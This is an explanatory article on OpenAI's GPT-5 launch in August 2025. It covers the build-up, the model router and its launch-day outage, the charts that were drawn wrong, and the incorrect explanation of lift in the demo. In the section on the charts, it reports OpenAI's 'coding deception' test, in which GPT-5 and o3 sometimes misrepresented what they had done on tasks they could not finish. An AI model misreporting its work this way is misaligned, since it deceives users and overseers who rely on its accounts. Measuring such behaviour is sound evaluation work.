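# The August 2025 launch of GPT-5 and its muted reception

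## What GPT-5 was expected to be

GPT-5 is an artificial-intelligence system that the American company OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Most people used it through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had launched in November 2022. It came after more than two years of waiting, and many users, commentators and officials judged it a small step. Some took it as a sign that AI progress was slowing down. These reactions combine three questions that all depend on what people had expected, but may well have different answers: how good the product was, how OpenAI behaved in announcing and launching it, and how fast the field as a whole was moving.

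### Models, training and AGI

GPT-5 belongs to a family of large language models. A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a stretch of writing, it calculates which fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. (The fragments have the name "tokens", and developers pay for the models by the token.)

OpenAI makes such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the public internet, through slight changes to its internal numbers whenever a prediction is wrong. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and reasons. Part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule marks the good attempts, and further training makes similar attempts more likely.

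For most of the GPT series' history, pre-training took up nearly all the effort. Until about September 2024, most language models received around 100 times as much computation in pre-training as in post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI then released reasoning models, which are trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The first was o1, followed by o3 and o4-mini. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in an interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, 2025) that o1 can work on a question for several minutes, while an ordinary GPT model replies at once.

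Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) in a model's final training run, excluding earlier experiments. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter uses it for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023) gives a looser sense that many people use, a hypothetical model that can do a wide range of tasks, and learn new ones, about as well as a person. Neither definition includes a test, so a claim that a model is "a step towards AGI" is very hard to check.

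### A hundredfold for each whole number

OpenAI's version numbers had come to indicate a model's size. According to Epoch AI, each whole number used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. In a company video about the training of GPT-4.5, partly transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, a speaker calls each major number "a 100x increment" by convention. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at the University of Tokyo in February 2025 that every number had come very close to a 100-fold increase over the last, and that each had brought a major new ability.

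*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, estimates that GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train and GPT-4 about 2.5 × 10²⁵, a little over 80 times as many. OpenAI never published GPT-4's number, so the second figure is an outsider's guess. If the pattern of a roughly hundredfold increase per version had held, GPT-5 would have taken something like 2.5 × 10²⁷. Half a version number stands for a tenfold increase, since two tenfold steps multiply to a hundred. Chen explained the ".5" in GPT-4.5 to Kantrowitz this way, saying that the model's performance was where one more order of magnitude of compute should put it, as it had been in the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5.

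The name "GPT-5" therefore led informed observers to expect a very large training run. Most people knew nothing about training runs, but they remembered what GPT-4 had been like to use, or what newspapers had reported about it. Reuters' *OpenAI's long-awaited GPT-5 model nears release* (2025) gives the best-known example of its improvement: GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10% on the bar exam, and GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated one. By OpenAI's own numbering convention that was only half a step, yet the improvement looked large. A larger training run would bring a similar gain in ability only if additional compute kept improving models as much as it had before. OpenAI was also free to ignore the convention and give the number 5 to any model it chose.

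GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, a shorter wait than the roughly 33 months between GPT-3 in mid-2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Few people outside the field had been waiting for GPT-4, but after ChatGPT a great many were waiting for GPT-5.

### From a denial to a confirmation

Altman first had to address GPT-5 barely a month after GPT-4's release. An open letter had called on AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, and an early version claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. On 13 April 2023 (14 April in some accounts), Altman joined an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by video link, where the researcher Lex Fridman interviewed him. "We are not, and won't for some time," Altman said, as Gizmodo quoted him, and he called the letter "sort of silly" on that point. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief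 Sam Altman*, he added that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter did not cover.

In a less noticed remark at MIT that month, he said "I think we're at the end of the era" of "giant, giant models" and that OpenAI would make its models better in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). Anyone who took this at face value would have expected GPT-5 to break with the hundredfold pattern. But OpenAI seems not to have acted on it for some time, because within months it had started work on a giant model.

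In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that much work remained before GPT-5 (McKay, *OpenAI Files Trademark Application for GPT-5*). On 18 July OpenAI applied to register the name as a US trademark (USPTO 2023). The broadly worded application covered software for processing, generating and understanding language. Companies file trademark applications to reserve names, so the filing was not evidence that a model existed. Still, according to Epoch AI, many people expected OpenAI to release a "GPT-5" as early as November 2023.

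In an interview published on 13 November that year, Altman confirmed to the Financial Times that OpenAI was developing GPT-5. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, the model would need more data than its predecessors, and OpenAI planned to gather it from public sources and other organisations. The model would be more advanced than GPT-4, though Altman said it was technically hard to predict in what way. He gave no release date. He also said OpenAI expected to raise a lot more money from Microsoft, its largest investor, which had reportedly put in $10 billion earlier that year. He considered large models one core piece of how to build AGI, with many other pieces to be added.

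These statements were fairly careful, and GPT-5 did not come out in the next twelve months, while competition grew. According to Reuters, Google and Anthropic had released models comparable to GPT-4 during 2023, and within a year Meta's Llama 3 models, which anyone could download, were about level with it too.

### Orion

OpenAI's official GPT-5 project was code-named Orion. In December 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that it had been under way for more than 18 months, which puts its start around mid-2023, between Altman's denial and his confirmation. *GPT 5*, a dated log of statements about the model, reproduces the article's main passages. Microsoft had expected to see the model around mid-2024. OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months.

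The model was late partly because of engineering problems. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explains in the video that Lockwood transcribes that a single cluster could not supply enough compute for the run, so OpenAI had to train across several. Reuters also reported that hardware failures become more likely as the system grows, and that researchers may not learn how good a model is until the end of a run that lasts months.

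Training text was also in short supply, because earlier models had already used most of the text on the public internet. A run with ten times the compute could not simply have ten times the data. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had warned of this in 2024. In an OpenAI video, a speaker says that the company mostly lacked compute up to GPT-4, and that from GPT-4.5 on it lacked data in some respects. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) also cites the cost of data centres, and describes the whole industry as facing diminishing returns from pre-training.

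On 12 February 2025, Altman announced in a post on X, preserved by Willison (2025), that OpenAI would next release Orion as GPT-4.5, its last model without a chain of reasoning steps. GPT-5 would follow as "a system that integrates a lot of our technology, including o3", and OpenAI would no longer release o3 separately. Altman also responded to a complaint about the model picker, the menu where ChatGPT users had to choose among a growing number of confusingly named models. "We hate the model picker as much as you do," he wrote. When someone asked for dates, he answered "weeks / months".

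This post changed what the name GPT-5 meant. Until then it had meant the next giant model, and now it meant a product that would combine the fast models with the reasoning models so that users would not have to choose between them. Altman did not say that the hundredfold step had been abandoned. Ten days earlier, he had told a Japanese audience that GPT-3 and GPT-4 belonged to the age of pre-training, while GPT-5 and GPT-6 would use reinforcement learning and would be like discovering new science. This wording is a back-translation from Japanese in the log *GPT 5*. Someone who followed both statements could reasonably conclude that GPT-5 would be better than GPT-4 and different in kind.

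OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, first to developers and to subscribers who paid $200 a month. It cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's everyday model (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). OpenAI was not sure it would keep offering the model to developers.

GPT-4.5's gains over GPT-4o were real but hard to see. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 gave false answers 37.1% of the time, against 61.8% for GPT-4o. On a coding benchmark it scored 45%, above GPT-4o's 23.1% but below the 60.4% of o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* quotes Altman's warning that "This isn’t a reasoning model and won’t crush benchmarks". In OpenAI's own comparisons, people preferred GPT-4.5's replies to GPT-4o's by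 around 60 to 40, but GPT-4o won four rounds out of five in an informal online poll by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher and a founding member of OpenAI.

In notes that Willison excerpts, Karpathy wrote that the model had used ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and that "Everything is a little bit better", though not in ways that were easy to point to. He recalled an event two years earlier at which he and others had looked for prompts where GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but striking ones had been hard to find then, too. If he is right, a tenfold increase in compute never felt like much on individual prompts, and some of the drama that people remembered about GPT-4 came from its exam results, or from never having tried anything like it before.

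Accounts differ on whether Orion failed. The Information reported in the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had meant it to become GPT-5, but released it as GPT-4.5 because the effort had not produced a better model. Chen gave Kantrowitz a different account on launch day. He said that OpenAI names its models according to the trend, that GPT-4.5 performed as projected, and that returns to scale had not changed. He added that OpenAI stopped and restarted training runs for every model.

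These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a model can improve exactly as much as predicted for ten times the compute and still disappoint people who had hoped for the gains from a hundred times. Chen was also promoting a product that day. Epoch AI cautiously agrees with the press that GPT-4.5 was "likely also an attempt" at a GPT-5.

Kantrowitz also asked Chen whether GPT-5 would struggle to meet the expectations around it. Chen did not think so, because OpenAI now had two ways to improve its models, more pre-training and more reasoning, and GPT-5 could combine them.

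### The last months

Altman sometimes tried to lower expectations. In January 2025, after a rumour spread on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, he told his followers that it had not and asked them to cut their expectations a hundredfold (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*).

In early April Altman changed the February plan, announcing that OpenAI would release o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, separately and that GPT-5 would follow some months later. He said that combining everything into one system had proved harder than OpenAI had thought, that the company needed enough computing capacity for the demand it expected, and that the extra time would allow a much better GPT-5 than first planned. Both reasoning models came out on 16 April, adding to the list of models users had to choose from. Because OpenAI's best reasoning work reached the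 public four months before GPT-5 did, part of what might have made GPT-5 look new was already familiar by August. In June Altman said on a podcast that he expected GPT-5 to be released that summer, according to ICAI's *OpenAI’s GPT‑5 Promises Simplified, Unified AI Interface This Summer*.

Altman's remarks grew more dramatic as the launch approached. In a July podcast interview, he said he had given GPT-5 an emailed question that he could not answer himself, and that it made him feel "useless" when the model answered at once. He also compared the making of the model to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and spoke of scientists who look at their creation and wonder what they have done. These remarks described his feelings, and nobody could check them against the model before its release, but they raised expectations well beyond the promise that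 users would no longer have to choose a model from a menu.

At an OpenAI press briefing on 6 August, the day before the release, Altman called GPT-5 "a significant step along the path to AGI" and said that it offered "PhD-level" ability across a wide range of tasks. He said that talking to GPT-3 had been like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 like talking to a college student, and GPT-5 like talking to an expert with a doctorate. This comparison presents the three whole-number versions as evenly spaced steps, as the old convention did, but with education in place of compute. Altman added that GPT-5 does not keep learning from experience once it is in use and so still lacks something important for AGI. The same day he posted on X, without explanation, a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from the *Star Wars* films.

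Some assessments before the launch were more restrained. Two anonymous testers with early access told Reuters that GPT-5's ability to code and to solve problems in science and mathematics had impressed them. They also said that the leap from GPT-4 was not as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Two testers are a small sample, and the report does not describe what they tried. But they formed their judgement before the launch, so problems on launch day cannot explain it.

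Navin Chaddha, a venture capitalist whose fund had no stake in OpenAI, told Reuters that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had created "an enormous amount of anticipation", and that people hoped GPT-5 would move AI beyond chat to carrying out whole tasks by itself. Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, wrote on X that he was excited to see how the public would receive GPT-5.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to want a warm reception. It was valued at $300 billion and was reportedly in talks about a share sale at $500 billion. Fortune (2025) reported on launch day that OpenAI was struggling to stay the clear leader in a crowded field and was counting on GPT-5 to put it back in front. On the morning of 7 August 2025, paying ChatGPT users still had to choose for themselves from a menu that included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had scheduled a livestream for later that day.

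## The model router and its failure on launch day

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced most of that menu with a single default called GPT-5. The name covered several models and a router, software that chose which of them answered each message. Altman called the router the "autoswitcher". Five days after the launch, Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users had assumed GPT-5 was one new model. This affected how they judged it, because the quality of an answer depended on the router's choice as well as on the models themselves.

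### The models behind the name

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the company's safety testing, gives the parts separate names. The fast model, gpt-5-main, replies at once and was meant for most questions. The thinking model, gpt-5-thinking, is a reasoning model like o3. Each has a mini version.

GPT-5 pro, or gpt-5-thinking-pro, is the thinking model at a setting that uses more computing power to run several lines of reasoning in parallel on the same question. Because the underlying model is the same, OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for it. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), outside experts preferred GPT-5 pro to the ordinary thinking model on 67.8% of more than 1,000 work-related prompts. A smaller "nano" version was available only to developers through the API, the interface that connects their software to OpenAI's models.

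OpenAI named a predecessor for each model:

| GPT-5 model | Predecessor | Where people used it at launch |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | ChatGPT, for most messages |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT, after a user reached the usage limit |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | ChatGPT, for harder messages; API |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | ChatGPT, after the limit; API |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | API |
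| gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3-pro | ChatGPT, on the Pro and Team plans |

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT's default line-up along with GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.5 does not appear among the predecessors of the GPT-5 models. The GPT-5 family continued the everyday model and the reasoning models, while GPT-4.5, a very large model that began as Orion, had no direct successor.

The fast and thinking models had also improved by different amounts. OpenAI used an automated grader to check the factual claims in replies to prompts like those ChatGPT users send. The fast model's rate of wrong claims was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, while the thinking model's was 65% lower than o3's. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* likewise describes the fast model as a much smaller leap than the thinking model. A user whose messages all went to the fast model would therefore have seen only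 the smaller improvement.

### How the router chose

The router chose a model for each message based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, whether the answer needed tools such as web search, and what the user had explicitly asked for. Typing "think hard about this" was enough to call up the thinking model. The router had to choose quickly, before any model had tried the question, so it had to estimate the difficulty. This is hard because a request can look easier or harder than it is. "Is 1,001 a prime number?" looks like a request for a simple fact, but takes some working out (it is 7 × 11 × 13). Tidying up a three-page letter looks like a lot of work, but a fast model may do it well.

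OpenAI kept training the router on data from real use, including when users switched models, how often they preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. If someone got a quick answer and then switched to the thinking model, for instance, that suggested the router's first choice had been wrong. The first two signals record what people liked, which isn't always what was true, since a person who wants a quick reply may be happy with a plausible mistake. OpenAI gave no figure in its launch post for how often the router chose well, and did not explain how it weighed the signals.

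Users who reached their usage limits were also switched to the mini models, regardless of how difficult their questions were. Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, had unlimited access. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan had "significantly higher usage than free users", but gave no number for either allowance.

Paying users still had a short model picker and could bypass the router by choosing GPT-5 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Free users could influence the router's choice mainly by asking for more thought in their messages. OpenAI seems to have regarded the arrangement as temporary, since it planned to combine the fast and thinking abilities in a single model "in the near future".

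Developers using the API had no router and chose directly among the thinking model and its mini and nano versions. Their tests of GPT-5 therefore always used a reasoning model, while tests in ChatGPT used a changing mixture of models. OpenAI's launch evaluations were closer to the developers' experience, because the company ran them at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might encounter. A developer and a free user could give opposite verdicts on launch day and both be right about what they had seen. The router can't explain every complaint, because Goldman reports that developers also complained of degraded performance.

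### What went wrong on 7 August

On 8 August, Altman wrote on X that the autoswitcher had broken the day before and was "out of commission for a chunk of the day", and as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He did not say how long the outage lasted or how many messages it affected. According to Axios, the fault kept some queries from reaching the reasoning model, so people got quick answers to questions that needed more reasoning. Meanwhile, many users posted examples on social media of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in mathematics and geography.

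The outage was only one reason a user might have got a weak answer that day. Altman also said that OpenAI was changing the router's "decision boundary", the point at which a message counts as hard enough for the thinking model, so it had presumably been set wrongly even while the router was running. OpenAI had warned that full reasoning might take a few days to reach free users. Other users may have used up their allowance and been switched to a mini model. ChatGPT did not make it clear which model had replied, so users could not tell these cases apart. A screenshot of a silly mistake from 7 August is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI delivered to that user, but weak evidence of what the thinking model could do.

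Most people also could not go back to the model they had used the day before, because OpenAI had retired its older models in the consumer apps when it launched GPT-5. This surprised Willison (2025), who wrote about it in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*.

Some invented figures illustrate how much a broken router can matter. Suppose 20% of messages are hard. The thinking model gets 80% of the hard ones right, the fast model gets 30% right, and both get 95% of the easy ones right. If the router sends 70% of the hard messages to the thinking model and the rest to the fast model, the system gets 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of them right, and its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89%. If the router breaks and sends every hard message to the fast model, accuracy falls to 30% on hard messages and 82% overall.

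The last column of this table applies the same invented rates to a person who asks mostly hard questions:

| Hard messages that reach the thinking model | Accuracy on hard messages | Overall, if 20% of messages are hard | Overall, if 80% are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 92% | 83% |
| 70% | 65% | 89% | 71% |
| None | 30% | 82% | 43% |

An ordinary user in this example might not notice a seven-point drop in accuracy within a single day, but a user with hard questions would see accuracy fall from 71% to 43%. People testing whether GPT-5 deserved its name probably asked it hard questions, and they were also the most likely to publish their results. If so, the fault did the most damage among the first reviewers.

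### The repairs

OpenAI responded in less than a week. In a post on 8 August, Altman said that GPT-5 would seem smarter from that day. Besides a change to the decision boundary, he promised that ChatGPT would show more clearly which model was answering and make thinking easier to turn on manually, and that OpenAI would double the GPT-5 limits for Plus subscribers. He also said that traffic from developers had about doubled in 24 hours, which probably made the repairs harder.

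In the same invented example, lowering the decision boundary improves accuracy but raises costs. If a thinking answer costs ten times as much to produce as a fast one, a router that sends 70% of hard messages and no easy ones to the thinking model uses it for 14% of all messages, and the average message costs 2.26 times as much as a fast answer. If OpenAI lowers the boundary so that the router sends 90% of hard messages and 25% of easy ones, overall accuracy rises from 89% to 91%, but the average cost nearly doubles, to 4.42 times that of a fast answer. A quarter of the people with easy questions also wait longer for an answer that is no better. A provider has to balance accuracy against expense and waiting time, and a setting that suits one user will annoy another.

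On 12 August OpenAI let users choose between three modes for GPT-5. "Auto" left the decision to the router, "Fast" always used the fast model, and "Thinking" always used the reasoning model. OpenAI expected most users to want Auto. Plus subscribers got 3,000 messages a week with the reasoning model, and extra messages with its mini version after that. Paying users had GPT-4o back in the model picker, and a new setting let them add o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Thinking mini.

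Five days after the launch, a paying user could have a model picker about as long as the one GPT-5 was supposed to replace. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* argues that complexity "can't be eliminated, only shifted", and that when the router falls short the user has to do its work. By September users were complaining that GPT-5 Thinking took too long, and on 17 September OpenAI let paying users set the thinking time. "Standard" became the default, "Extended" kept the previous default for Plus subscribers, and Pro subscribers also got "Light" and "Heavy".

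### The arguments for and against routing

The clearest argument for a router is that it saves money. In the invented example, the router costs 2.26 units per message and gets 89% of messages right. Sending every message to the thinking model would cost ten units per message and get 92% right, assuming it does no better than the fast model on easy messages. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by September 2025, and at that scale the saving could determine whether free users get any reasoning at all. The router also gave reasoning to people who would never have picked a reasoning model from a menu, because they didn't know what one was. Altman had told reporters before the launch that the old menu was a "very confusing mess".

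Several engineers whom Goldman interviewed liked routing for other reasons. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the software company Anyscale, said it was hard to build one model that is best at everything, and that developers can upgrade one part of a routed system without disturbing the others. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose laboratory studies routing, said a router can keep older models useful, for example by sending them questions about facts that do not change. This second benefit had little relevance to GPT-5 at launch, because its router chose only among new models.

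The objections were mostly about control. Users could not see which model the router chose for them, and some suspected OpenAI of trying to mislead them. Goldman's account contains no evidence that it was, but the suspicion is understandable because OpenAI both paid for the computation and decided how much to use on each question. Users could not check whether they got a quick answer because their question was easy or because OpenAI wanted to save money.

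Routing could also make quality uneven, because two similar questions, or two messages in the same conversation, could go to models of quite different ability. Anand Chowdhary, co-founder of the sales-software company FirstQuadrant, told Goldman: "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." Jiaxuan You suspected that GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of a single question to different models and joined up the results, which would let small contradictions in. He said he could not confirm this, and OpenAI describes the router as picking a model for the answer, so it remains a guess. More plausibly, he thought that although routing is a simple idea, perfecting a router could be as hard as building Amazon's recommendation system, which took years.

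Many critics blamed the router for the bad reception, but William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told Goldman that the core problem was that GPT-5 did not feel like a leap, whereas each earlier version had. The timing partly supports him, because the backlash grew over the weekend after Altman announced the repair on Friday 8 August. The outage can explain some of the worst answers of the first day, but it can hardly explain complaints made after the repair, many of which were about the loss of GPT-4o.

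Aiden Chaoyang He, co-founder of the AI company TensorOpera, was harsher, saying that OpenAI had resorted to a router because it could not train a "super-large" model. But OpenAI had released a very large model, GPT-4.5, less than six months earlier, and its high price suggests that serving such a model to everyone was harder than training it. The router does not show how fast models were improving, since a company making quick progress would still want to save money on easy questions.

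### What became of the router

By early October 2025, OpenAI was also using the router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those that showed signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, sometimes overriding the user's choice of model. On 3 October, OpenAI announced that it had improved its fast model, by then called GPT-5 Instant, so that it handled such messages as well as the thinking model did. The router would now send them to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had selected Auto or any non-reasoning model.

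GPT-5.1, released on 12 November, moved some of the router's work into the models. The new Instant model could do a little reasoning on harder questions, and the Thinking model adjusted its thinking time more precisely to the task. OpenAI kept Auto alongside them.

The larger change came with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, reported that OpenAI had quietly removed the router for hundreds of millions of free users and subscribers to its $5 plan. In an update to its GPT-5.2 release notes, OpenAI confirmed that it was removing automatic switching to reasoning for the Free plan and Go, its low-cost subscription. These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still choose Thinking from a menu next to the message box. Automatic switching continued for Plus and Pro subscribers.

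OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice". That explanation is rather thin, since users lost an automatic option and kept a manual one. The Decoder points out that the new default was the fastest and cheapest model in the series, and blames a habit of expecting faster to mean better. Saving money and pleasing impatient users would have led to the same decision, so it is difficult to say which mattered more. There is some direct evidence of impatience, since in January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings in GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying it had observed that users preferred faster responses. Whatever the reason, free users who never opened the menu no longer got the benefit of a separate reasoning model, which had been the router's most generous effect.

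OpenAI phased out the router more slowly for paying users. It retired GPT-5 itself from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and on 17 March it moved Auto from the main picker to a configuration menu, as "Auto-switch to Thinking". In June it changed the picker to a scale of Instant, Medium, High and Extra High, with an optional switch from Instant to Medium. On 14 September 2026 OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers worldwide, except for safety purposes. Routing by difficulty had lasted four months for free users and a little over thirteen for Plus and Pro subscribers.

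Nishihara and You had both expected routing to stay. The critic from TensorOpera, He, had predicted that developers would alternate between routing specialised models and merging them into one, and what has happened in ChatGPT so far is closer to his forecast. When GPT-6 reached ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, paying users got GPT-6 Sol for every setting from Instant to Extra High, and the larger GPT-6 Astra for the Pro setting only. Free and Go users were due to get GPT-6 Luna from the next day. GPT-6 can begin an answer while it is still thinking and add to it later, which removes part of the reason for choosing between a fast model and a slow one. This arrangement is close to the single model OpenAI promised in August 2025, except that users still choose from a menu how hard it should think.

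## The wrong charts and the benchmark claims at the launch

Most people saw OpenAI present GPT-5 in the livestream on 7 August before they could try it or run into its faulty router. Two of the bar charts in the presentation were wrong, and the first demonstration included a mistaken explanation of how aeroplanes fly. Most of the benchmark figures OpenAI published that day were correct, but they got less attention than the mistakes.

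### Two bar charts

About five minutes into the video, OpenAI showed results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. According to the labels, GPT-5 solved 52.8% of the tasks without thinking and 74.9% with it, o3 solved 69.1%, and GPT-4o solved 30.8%. Kellogg (2025) described the chart in a Bluesky thread the same day. The labels were right, but FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that o3's bar was as tall as GPT-4o's when it should have been more than twice the height.

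The chart's oddities all seem to come from o3's bar. Landymore's *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* describes the bar for 52.8% as nearly twice as tall as the bar for o3's 69.1%. That roughly matches what viewers would see if OpenAI had drawn o3's bar at the height of GPT-4o's 30.8% and everything else correctly, since 52.8 is 1.7 times 30.8.

The chart of deception rates came about 25 minutes later. For its "coding deception" test, OpenAI gave a model programming tasks that it could not finish, for example because it had no network access, and counted how often the model misrepresented what it had done. The labels showed rates of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, yet o3's bar was about three times as tall. The error was in GPT-5's label, which OpenAI later corrected to 16.5%, a figure that fits the bars, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the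 GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. The system card, dated the day of the launch, gives rounded rates of 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for o3.

| Chart and bar | Label in the livestream | Height of the bar | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: GPT-5 without thinking | 52.8% | About right | 52.8% |
| Coding: GPT-5 with thinking | 74.9% | About right | 74.9% |
| Coding: o3 | 69.1% | Same as GPT-4o's | 69.1% |
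| Coding: GPT-4o | 30.8% | About right | 30.8% |
| Deception: GPT-5 | 50.0% | About a third of o3's | 16.5% |
| Deception: o3 | 47.4% | About right | 47.4% |

The coding chart made GPT-5 look better than it was. With thinking, its bar would have looked about 2.4 times as tall as o3's, when its score was only 1.08 times as high. Even without thinking, GPT-5 seemed to beat o3, when it was 16 points behind. That matters because many ChatGPT messages went to the fast model. The deception chart made GPT-5 look worse than it was. A viewer who trusted the label would have thought GPT-5 slightly more deceptive than o3, when its rate was about a third of o3's.

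Viewers noticed the errors within minutes. The AI researcher Ege Erdil posted a screenshot of the coding chart on X and called it one of the worst "chart crimes of the century", and The Verge reported the errors. OpenAI had already corrected the coding chart when Kellogg posted it, and he added the deception chart an hour later. Altman wrote on X, "wow a mega chart screwup from us earlier". OpenAI's official account apologised for an "unintentional chart crime", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*. Altman also replied on Reddit that the numbers were accurate and the bars wrong, which is true of the coding chart. OpenAI fixed the charts in its launch post but left the original video online.

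Several writers joked that GPT-5 must have made the charts. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Landymore wrote, and there is no evidence for it beyond the mistakes. A program that calculates the bars from the figures would be very unlikely to make either error, so a person or a model presumably set a height or a label separately, and nobody checked that the two matched. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5 was no help when someone asked it to judge the charts.

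### How a wing produces lift

The first live demonstration began between the two charts. A presenter said that using GPT-5 was like having a team of PhDs in your pocket, and asked it for a quick refresher on the Bernoulli effect (the drop in pressure where a fluid speeds up) and on why aeroplanes are shaped as they are. GPT-5 answered immediately, without extra thinking. According to its answer, the top of a wing is curved and the bottom flatter, so the air going over the top has farther to travel in the same time. That air therefore moves faster, its pressure drops, and the higher pressure underneath pushes the wing up.

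The phrase "in the same amount of time" is wrong. Nothing makes the air above the wing reach the back edge together with the air below it. The University of Cambridge's *Airflow across a wing* describes how the engineer Holger Babinsky filmed pulses of smoke flowing around a wing. The smoke above passed the back edge before the smoke below got there. He points out that a sail produces lift although the distance is the same on both sides. The wing's shape bends the flow of air, which creates the difference in pressure.

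NASA's *Equal Transit Theory Interactive* calls the equal-time story one of the most widely circulated incorrect explanations of lift. Scientific American notes that Bernoulli's theorem is sound but does not explain why the air above the wing speeds up. The equal-time story gives a false explanation for this. It also implies that an aeroplane flying upside down should be pushed towards the ground, yet stunt pilots regularly fly upside down.

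These objections predate GPT-5, and on launch day engineers and other readers of the forum Hacker News applied them to the demonstration. Martin, a blogger with some training in aerodynamics, wrote in *GPT-5 Hangover* that he had checked his notes from a 2003 Berkeley course and concluded that the explanation fell far short. Other readers replied that it was a reasonable simplification for a school pupil. This defence has some merit, because the answer gets the pressure difference right and Babinsky says that the error appears in textbooks and pilots' manuals. But a correct explanation can be just as short, and OpenAI had promised PhD-level knowledge.

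One wrong answer cannot show how often GPT-5 gets physics wrong. This one came from the quick mode, and the thinking model might have done better. A minute later the presenter asked for an interactive animation of the effect, and GPT-5 wrote nearly 400 lines of working code in about two minutes, with controls for air speed and wing angle. Many viewers would have found that impressive in 2023. OpenAI chose the question for a launch it had prepared for months, and apparently nobody who saw the answer beforehand knew it was wrong.

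### The claims with correct figures

OpenAI's launch post called GPT-5 "a significant leap in intelligence" and supported this mainly with benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 94.6% without tools such as code execution on AIME 2025, an American mathematics exam for strong secondary-school students. That is fewer than two wrong answers on average across the 30 problems in that year's two versions, so a better model could hardly have shown its advantage. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, acknowledged the general problem during the livestream, according to the transcript *OpenAI launches HIGHLY anticipated GPT-5 model as AI race ramps up* (2025). He said that OpenAI was starting to saturate the benchmarks, and that a move from 98% to 99% on one of them means you need something else to measure the model with.

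GPT-5 pro scored a record 88.4% without tools on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer even with a web search, and random guessing would get a quarter of them right. Most ChatGPT users, however, had no access to GPT-5 pro.

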